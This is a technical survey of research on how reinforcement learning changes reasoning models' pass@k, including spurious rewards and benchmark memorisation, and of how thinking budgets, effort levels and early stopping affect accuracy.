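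Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model can learn new solutions while its pass@256 falls. The benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

The derivative of pass@k with respect to a model's single-attempt success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, this is about 198 for a problem solved once in a thousand attempts and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ for one solved once in eight. If even one of eight rollouts succeeds during training, the model is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model writes, which can make it fail on other problems.

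Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance alone would produce some of the gains, because a second set of 256 attempts can succeed where the first failed. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that training can make new problems solvable. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

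### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to produce each step of a solution and still almost never produce all of them in one attempt. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If that rate rises to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time. Making existing steps more frequent can therefore let a model solve a problem that it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts.

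Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with made-up functions on strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter. Then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g turns that into "cbaa". The model first learned the single functions by next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to apply new pairs and chains longer than any it had trained on. The skill carried over to a different task as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

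The results depended greatly on what the model practised. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to combine them. They also argue that pass@k comparisons show no new ability mainly on tasks where the base model already does well.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the model must have learned beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had earlier imitated some two-part chains. Without that earlier training, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills rarely solved problems that needed two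 of those skills together.

Training on combinations also helps larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, in which the answer to one became an input to the next, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the untrained models could have solved the same chains with more tries. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tested this possibility in an artificial symbol-rewriting task with known pre-training data. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

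### What the model has to have seen first

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data Qwen was trained on before reinforcement learning, so nobody can say for certain which of its solutions are new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoids this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch, using only artificial arithmetic word problems.

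A program generates each problem from a graph that records which quantities depend on which others. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. A separate template supplies the story, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools, so the same calculation can appear in different settings. An attempt counts as correct only if every step and the final answer match the graph, which rules out lucky guesses.

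In the main experiment, the models learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model in 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | No gain from any of the four ranges |
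| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Gain after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Gain after training on 11–14 |

On the easiest problems, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues reported. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The last row is the clearest sign of new ability, because the models improved on problems longer than any they had trained on. The gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or too hard. On the hardest, GRPO would have had almost no successes to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

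They next tested whether a skill carries over to a new setting. During pre-training, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems, if any, in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty. The skill did not transfer when the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data. At 1%, the models could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting. Their solutions to the easier problems mostly copied structures from the familiar setting, while those to harder problems had more new structures.

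Many developers now add mid-training, a stage of next-token prediction on data close to what reinforcement learning will use. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of splitting a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. They estimate that one reinforcement learning problem with six rollouts takes as much computation as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. For problems of 11–14 operations, using 80% of the computation for mid-training and 20% for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. For problems of 15–20 operations, giving reinforcement learning a larger share worked better. On these hardest problems, using both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

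A last experiment changed the reward to

R = α · (answer correct) + (1 − α) · (share of steps correct)

Rewarding the steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems that take 15–20 operations. A reward weighted 20% on the answer and 80% on the steps worked well. The graph supplies the reliable step labels that DeepSeek lacked, but real problems seldom come with one.

These experiments offer a plausible reason for the conflicting results. Base models have already trained on a lot of school and competition mathematics, so tests in those subjects mostly show existing skills becoming more reliable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) fits this account. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly trained model, but mainly raised pass@1 when the model had first learned to imitate solutions to the same questions. The exact thresholds are unlikely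 to carry over to real subjects, where operations can't simply be counted and a 1% share means something different in a much broader collection of text.

### Gains from random rewards

Much of this research relies on Qwen models, which can improve for reasons that have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

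| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit of reasoning by writing Python code without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code this way in 65% of its answers, and it got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with useless rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

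A random reward should push each token up as often as down. In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping in GRPO's formula. With a limit of 20%, clipping on average pushes a token's probability down if it has risen by more than 20%, and up if it has fallen by more than 20%. A token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

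Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's answers were often memorised. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the exact wording of 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen did not complete the exact wording of any problem. Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format lowered the base model's accuracy, so much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the format.

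The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. With correct rewards, Qwen also scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, but Llama did not. This is modest evidence of new ability, because the untrained model might do as well with more attempts.

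Memorisation accounts well for the size of the gains on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that the useless rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) regards the cause as unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models, and one found gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how much pre-training a model has had. Early versions of a model barely improved under any reward, later ones learned from correct rewards, and random rewards also led to high accuracy in some runs from the middle of training.

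Contamination affects the pass@k dispute as well. A base model that has memorised a solution will find it within a few hundred attempts, which makes reinforcement learning seem to add nothing. Yue and colleagues also saw the pass@k curves cross with Llama, so memorised answers in Qwen can't be the whole explanation.

### Larger models and longer tasks

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 14 pairs of base and finished models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The tasks required models to use tools over several turns, which base models have seldom seen in their training text. The benchmarks check intermediate actions, so a lucky final answer counts for less.

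The finished models usually won at one attempt, and the base models overtook them in most cases within 128. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma 4 31B completed over 85% of tasks at least once, against 56% for the finished version. Training had made the model more consistent in both directions:

| Result in 128 attempts on WebShop | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
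| Always succeeds | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The crossing came at about three attempts for this model, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed no crossing within 128 attempts. Larger base models seem to have more ability that reinforcement learning could reduce.

This is weaker evidence about reasoning training than it appears from the numbers. Oh and colleagues turned off the finished models' thinking mode in the main comparison. They also gave the base models a special prompt and more forgiving software for calling tools, which raised the base models' average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained the finished models, so other kinds of fine-tuning may have caused some of the loss.

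The loss also depends on the training method. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its pass@1 rose to 46.5% but its pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made sampling more random on puzzles the model kept failing, pass@1 rose to 61.1% and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%.

Among models that do write long traces, the results are mixed. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested four of them on 1,060 new competition problems with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting models at high k. Of the two with 7 billion, one stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 128, and the other ended level with its starting model. *LUMOS* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning's advantage narrowed considerably at 32 billion parameters,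 where it seemed to come mainly from needing fewer attempts.

The broad mechanism probably applies to frontier models too, since they also learn from their own successful attempts after pretraining on an enormous amount of text. How much ability reinforcement learning adds to them is much less certain. The largest models in these comparisons have about 35 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and most had far less reinforcement learning. Developers continue to increase it, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning. But that result is an average accuracy, which would rise whether the model was finding new solutions or more reliably producing ones it could already find. Frontier models have also solved open mathematical problems, but crediting reinforcement learning with those solutions would require testing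 the base model with the same tools and number of attempts. Outsiders can't run that test when developers keep the base model private.

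## How thinking time is set, and what happens when it is varied

A base model can overtake its trained version when both get more attempts. The ranking of two models can also change when both get more tokens per attempt, so a score at one thinking budget is a poor guide to the score at another. Developers offer several ways to set the budget, and researchers have tested how it affects accuracy.

### Caps, effort levels and routers

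With no outside control, a trace ends when the model writes the closing marker, which R1 does later on harder problems.

The simplest way to limit thinking time from outside the model is to cap its output tokens. The software stops the model at the cap whether or not it has answered. Thinking counts toward the cap, so a user can pay for a long trace and get no answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the trace and answer.

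Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, avoids empty answers by forcing the thinking to end. When the trace reaches the user's limit, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must now answer, followed by the marker that ends the thinking section. The model then answers from what it has worked out so far.

An effort level is a request for more or less thinking that doesn't fix the number of tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software writes the chosen level into Claude's prompt, so the model receives it along with the question. At low effort, Claude still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at high effort.

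When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a separate program that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. The router chose based on the type of conversation, the apparent difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trained the router partly on users' behaviour, such as when they switched models by hand.

With adaptive thinking, Claude decides on each request whether to think at all, so a conversation can contain some turns with a trace and some without. Software can also run several attempts in parallel and take the most common answer or have a model combine the attempts.

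Anthropic has moved from token budgets to effort levels. Claude Opus 4.5 and other models of its generation needed a thinking budget in tokens. AWS lists that setting as deprecated on Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects it with an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Google made a similar change, replacing the token budget of Gemini 2.5 with a thinking level in Gemini 3.

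The current Claude models and GPT-6.1 offer the same five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

| Model | Default effort | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the thinking before its first response, and only up to high effort |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, up to high effort |
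| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium | Yes |

Users can't turn thinking off in GPT-6 Astra either, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Both companies let developers change the effort level partway through a conversation.

Capability does not rise steadily with effort. Anthropic's *Effort* reports that most of Fable 5.2's gain in capability comes at the high setting or below. Above that, the gains are uneven, and max costs more than xhigh but often adds little. The same level can also mean different amounts of thinking in different models, as it does in Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Newer models may also need less text for the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

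Effort levels are imprecise research tools because they change more than the trace. At low effort, Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls, and Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check in a long task. At the highest levels, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 start other agents to review its work. A better score at high effort could come from any of these changes. To isolate the effect of longer reasoning, researchers mostly use open models whose traces they can cut or extend.

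### Stretching and cutting a trace

In August 2024, a month before o1 was released, Snell and colleagues studied how to match computation to a problem's difficulty in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. A model could revise one answer repeatedly, or write many answers in parallel for a scoring network to choose from. Revision worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of the two worked best on harder ones. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched the accuracy of sampling many answers and picking the best, with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 sampled answers per problem.

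Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on just 1,000 questions with long reasoning traces, then controlled the length of the model's own traces as it generated them. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. To lengthen one, the software replaces the model's closing marker with "Wait", so the model continues reasoning and may recheck its work.

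Lengthening the model's thinking raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off after about six uses of "Wait", and more uses could send the model into repetitive loops.

Budget forcing changes the length of a trace without warning the model. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length stated in the prompt. During training, each question came with a random target of between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and the reward was:

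R = c − α · | n_target − n_actual |

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that hits its target earns 1, and one that misses by 1,000 tokens in either direction earns 0.7. Another version treats the target as a maximum:

R = c · clip( α · (n_target − n_actual) + 0.5 , 0 , 1 )

A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, one that uses 1,000 fewer tokens earns 0.8, and one that runs over by 1,667 tokens or more earns nothing. At the same token limits, L1 solved considerably more problems than a model cut short by s1's method, probably because L1 could choose an approach that fit the limit. Effort levels may work similarly, with the model learning during training what each level requires.

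### Too much thinking and too little

Reasoning models often keep reasoning long after they could have answered. Chen and colleagues reported in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) that an early Qwen reasoning model worked through more than ten solutions when asked to add 2 and 3.

The waste is larger on harder questions. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3.5-4B after 4,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, when 96% of its responses were unfinished. Making it answer at that point raised its accuracy by 56.2 points over leaving those responses incomplete. With no tight limit, the model averaged 11,150 tokens per question, so on many questions it evidently had a usable answer less than halfway through, although nobody had shown that it could tell which ones.

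Models sometimes perform worse when they think than when they answer directly. In *DART*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with thinking turned on and off. Thinking lowered the score from 60.4% to 59.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 71.3% to 66.5% for the 14-billion one and from 79.9% to 72.6% for the 32-billion one. Thinking helped all three models on mathematics.

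*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks designed to provoke this kind of failure. In one, the question says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant details such as the probability that one of them is a particular variety, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is two, but Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o-series models were better at ignoring such details, but when a question only resembled a famous problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution.

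In another of their tasks, models had to predict students' grades from data on their habits. With little reasoning, they relied sensibly on hours of study, but with more, they gave weight to less predictive features such as sleep and stress. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to elicit such failures, so the results show that longer thinking can lower accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

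On hard problems, a model can also abandon a good idea too soon. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, called this underthinking. They found that wrong answers from o1-like models contained more changes of approach than right ones, and that many of the abandoned approaches were sound. They raised accuracy on the models they tested by lowering the probability of words such as "alternatively" for a while after each new idea began.

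The remedy did not always work. *EntroCut* (Yan, Liu and Wang, 2026) tested it on two small models distilled from R1, using four sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell in all eight combinations of model and problem set, for instance from 55.8% to 51.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Yan and colleagues were comparing the remedy with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully. Blocking words like "wait" entirely lowered accuracy further, to 46.3% for the same model. Some of the hesitation in a trace is evidently useful, and a rule based on words can't separate it from the rest.

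How long a model thinks is an unreliable sign of how hard the problem is. Su and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Iacobacci and colleagues, found that models often misjudge a problem's difficulty and fail to think long enough about the hard ones.

### One long trace or several short ones

A user with a budget of 24,000 tokens can have the model generate one long trace or several shorter ones. The shorter traces can run in parallel, so they finish sooner, and a mistake in one does not carry over to the others. But each has fewer tokens in which to reach an answer.

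Iacobacci and colleagues compared these options on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. One option took a vote among three traces. Another, which they call Summary, gave the three answers back to the model and asked it to consolidate them into one. At a total of 24,000 thinking tokens, the scores were:

| Model | Test | One trace | Vote of three | Summary of three |
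|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

Iacobacci and colleagues compared voting among three or five traces with one longer trace at the same total computation. Voting did better in 6 of the 30 comparisons, worse in 21 and equally well in 3. These results don't support their paper's claim that voting is among the better uses of computation. They suspect that formatting sometimes kept their software from extracting answers for the vote, which would make voting look worse than it is.

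The case for Summary is stronger, at least for Qwen3-8B. But with only 8,000 tokens in total, the two weaker models did worse on both tests with Summary than with a single trace. Traces of 2,000 tokens are probably too short for those models to get far on an AIME problem, and combining several poor attempts does not help much.

All of these differences are uncertain. One problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, and the AIME 2025 scores are all multiples of 6.7, which suggests that Iacobacci and colleagues used only 15 problems. They also describe each budget as a minimum, enforced with "Wait", so the actual totals may not have been equal.

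Choosing the most common of several answers written without thinking works less well than generating a single answer with thinking. Lee and colleagues tested this with seven direct answers from Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, voting scored 84.8%, against 85.6% for a single response with thinking, and used about twice as many tokens. On the harder OlympiadBench, voting scored 58.7% against 71.5% and used two and a half times as many tokens.

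Voting seems better suited to questions that need little reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, where Dip and colleagues had found self-checking harmful, voting among five sampled answers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 76.5% to 78.4% but used five times as many tokens. At least one of the five answers was right on 85.2% of the questions, so a better way of choosing among them would have raised accuracy further.

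### A training limit that outlasts training

Reinforcement learning also sets a thinking budget, because developers cap the length of each rollout. Long rollouts use a lot of compute, and one that reaches the cap without an answer normally gets no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether this cap still affects a model after training.

Researchers took three small models that could already reason at length and trained them with GRPO on competition mathematics, capping their output well below its usual length. They then tested each trained model and its original version on AIME 2024 and 2025 at a range of length limits. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

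| Model | Training cap (tokens) | Change at the cap | Largest test limit | Change at that limit | Average length at that limit, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | 64,000 | −30.2 | 27,320 → 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | 64,000 | −24.6 | 27,320 → 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | 16,000 | −24.8 | 6,850 → 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | 16,000 | −20.6 | 6,850 → 1,900 |
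| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | 16,000 | −25.4 | 6,110 → 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | 16,000 | −13.1 | 6,110 → 1,970 |

Each row averages three training runs, and the reversal appeared in all 18 runs. The trained models could write more at the larger limits but rarely did. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization.

The gains at the token cap look larger than they are because the starting models seldom finished within it. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens on every AIME problem. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made it answer at the cap, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points, about a quarter of the 34.8-point gain. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting better reasoning within the cap.

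Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried to undo the loss with s1's method. Each time the model trained at 4,000 tokens finished, the software removed its answer and added "Wait", up to four times. With a 64,000-token limit, accuracy did not change on AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop early.

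That conclusion is plausible, but the forced continuations added only about 2,600 tokens. This would bring the average AIME trace to under 8,000 tokens, far short of the starting model's 27,000. Stating a budget in the prompt didn't reliably help either, because models that weren't trained on such instructions mostly ignored them.

The effect also appeared outside mathematics training, when Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 problems from 104 kinds of automatically generated puzzle. On AIME, Qwen3.5-4B again gained 31.1 points at 4,000 tokens and lost 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron gained almost nothing at its cap but lost 10.6 points at 16,000.

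On science and programming questions, the shorter traces lower scores much less. At a 64,000-token limit, the Qwen model trained on mathematics at 8,000 tokens scored 2.2 points below its starting version on GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 point below it on LiveCodeBench. Its average trace length fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on GPQA-Diamond and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench. A user would probably prefer the trained model for such work. The Nemotron model trained at 2,000 tokens gained 4.0 points on GPQA-Diamond.

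### What causes the loss

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8,000-token cap, changing one part of the method at a time. They also fine-tuned it on two sets of its own correct answers, without reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on AIME.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
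| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| A different set of hard problems | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Unfinished rollouts left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty for nearing the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished rollouts made to answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| No division by length (Dr. GRPO) | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Stronger KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 32.4% | 70.1% |
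| Fine-tuning on naturally short traces | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% |

At 16,000 tokens, which is past its training cap, the standard model still scored higher than the starting model, with 56.5% against 34.2%. At 32,000 tokens the standard model still scored 56.5%, but the starting model reached 65.4%.

How training handled unfinished rollouts made the most difference. In standard GRPO they receive zero reward, which discourages long reasoning when the problems are hard enough to need it. Training on easier problems, where rollouts rarely reach the token cap, preserved most of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens. When the software forced an answer from each unfinished rollout and scored it, the accuracy loss at 64,000 almost vanished, but so did the gain at 8,000, because the model had little incentive left to finish sooner.

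Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the update helped only slightly, perhaps because every success the model could learn from was still a short one.

Liu and colleagues' correction for length bias in GRPO made little difference here, so the length bias was not the cause. The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference version, had almost no effect at 0.001, the strength DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. At ten times that strength, the model kept much more of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens but lost much of the gain at 8,000.

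The fine-tuning runs show that the loss can occur without reinforcement learning. Both training sets contained correct answers with traces of up to about 4,000 tokens. In one set, the model had finished its reasoning by itself, while in the other, the software had cut a longer trace and made the model answer. Only training on the cut traces damaged performance at large budgets, so short examples are not harmful in themselves. The harm seems to come from examples that teach a model to stop before its reasoning is complete.

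No version kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the starting model's accuracy at 64,000. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and each variant was trained only once, so the small differences mean little. All three models were small, with at most about 5 billion active parameters. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several caps or telling the model its budget, but they tested neither.

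R1-Zero's response length and score both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the token limit on rollouts, as one would expect if the old limit had been limiting the model's performance. Comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning, including those based on pass@k, can depend on the token limit as well as the number of attempts.

### Predicting how much thinking a problem needs

Ideally, thinking time would be matched to a problem's difficulty before the model starts work. Lee and colleagues tried to do this by asking Qwen3-8B whether each problem needed thinking, which saved 4% of tokens on MATH-500 and none on OlympiadBench. They also asked the model how confident it was and had it think only when its confidence was low. This saved 25% of tokens on OlympiadBench, but accuracy fell from 71.5% to 54.9%.

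Training can improve such predictions somewhat. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model three mathematics problems at once, with a shared limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens. Before each problem, the model had to either skip it or predict whether solving it would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned a reward only if the prediction was also right.

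With the hardest problems placed first and a limit of 512 tokens, the trained model solved an average of 0.93 problems out of three, compared with 0.15 before training. Much of this gain came from practice at working under a limit, since a version trained without predicting how many tokens it would need solved 0.68. With 1,024 tokens, the version without predictions did slightly better, at 1.19 against 1.12, so the predictions helped only when tokens were very scarce.

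Lee and colleagues had more success with DART, a system that has the model first write two quick answers to each problem without thinking. If the answers match, DART accepts them; otherwise the model thinks, with a budget based on how uncertain it was about each token of the drafts. The method works because a model rarely repeats itself by chance on a problem it cannot do, although two drafts can still agree on the same mistake. If the model's most common answer has a probability of 90%, both drafts will give that answer 81% of the time, compared with 16% if the probability is 40%.

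| Model and test | Never thinking | Always thinking | DART | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 49.8% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B, OlympiadBench | 51.5% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, HumanEval | 79.9% | 72.6% | 95.1% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OlympiadBench | 63.6% | 66.1% | 69.1% | 32% |

DART matched or beat constant thinking in 13 of 14 comparisons and used 32% to 73% fewer thinking tokens. The saving is smaller when the count includes drafts and final answers. For Qwen3-8B, it was 35% of all tokens on MATH-500 and 9% on OlympiadBench.

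Some of the gains in accuracy are doubtful. To compare drafts on programming problems, DART ran them on the benchmark's own tests, which a real user would not have. With thinking always on, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored 53.0% and 54.0% on OlympiadBench, well below the 8-billion-parameter model's 71.5%, so something in the set-up probably lowered the larger models' scores. For Qwen3-8B, the differences in accuracy between DART and always thinking were not statistically significant on the two mathematics tests. The safest reading is that DART gives about the same accuracy with fewer tokens.

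Agreement between drafts accounted for most of the system's performance. With agreement alone and no predicted budget, Qwen3-8B scored 87.6% on MATH-500 and 70.4% on OlympiadBench, very close to the full system. A separate classifier that Lee and colleagues trained to decide which problems needed thinking also gave agreement far more weight than uncertainty.

Other methods decide when to stop while the model is thinking, some by reading its internal activity. EntroCut, from Yan and colleagues, uses only the model's output. Each time the model writes a word like "Wait", the software tries out the start of a final answer, measures the model's confidence in the next few tokens, and ends the thinking if that confidence is high enough. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on AIME 2024, this cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 51.7%. On AIME 2025, EntroCut scored 38.1%,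 while stopping at a fixed length scored 37.0% with almost the same number of tokens, so the confidence check added little there.

Dip and colleagues made the decision later still, after a complete first attempt. They trained a small model to predict which of Qwen3-4B's answers a second check would correct. Checking only those answers gave 76.3% accuracy on MATH-500, slightly better than checking everything, and made fewer right answers wrong. A simpler predictor did nearly as well, using signs such as whether the attempt had run out of tokens and how many it had used. But doubling the first attempt's token limit was about as accurate as the selective checks and used 28% fewer tokens.

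## Tests on puzzles and unfamiliar problems

The link between thinking and difficulty is easier to study when researchers can set the difficulty themselves. With a puzzle, they can add a disk or block without changing the rules, and a short program can check every move a model proposes and the final position.

Testing models on puzzles also avoids relying on exams they may have seen in training. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) note in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models scored lower. The models may have done better on the 2024 exam because its problems were in their training data.

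### Apple's four puzzles

The last column of the table shows roughly where reasoning models stopped succeeding, which varied by model.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size n | Near-total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n stacked disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
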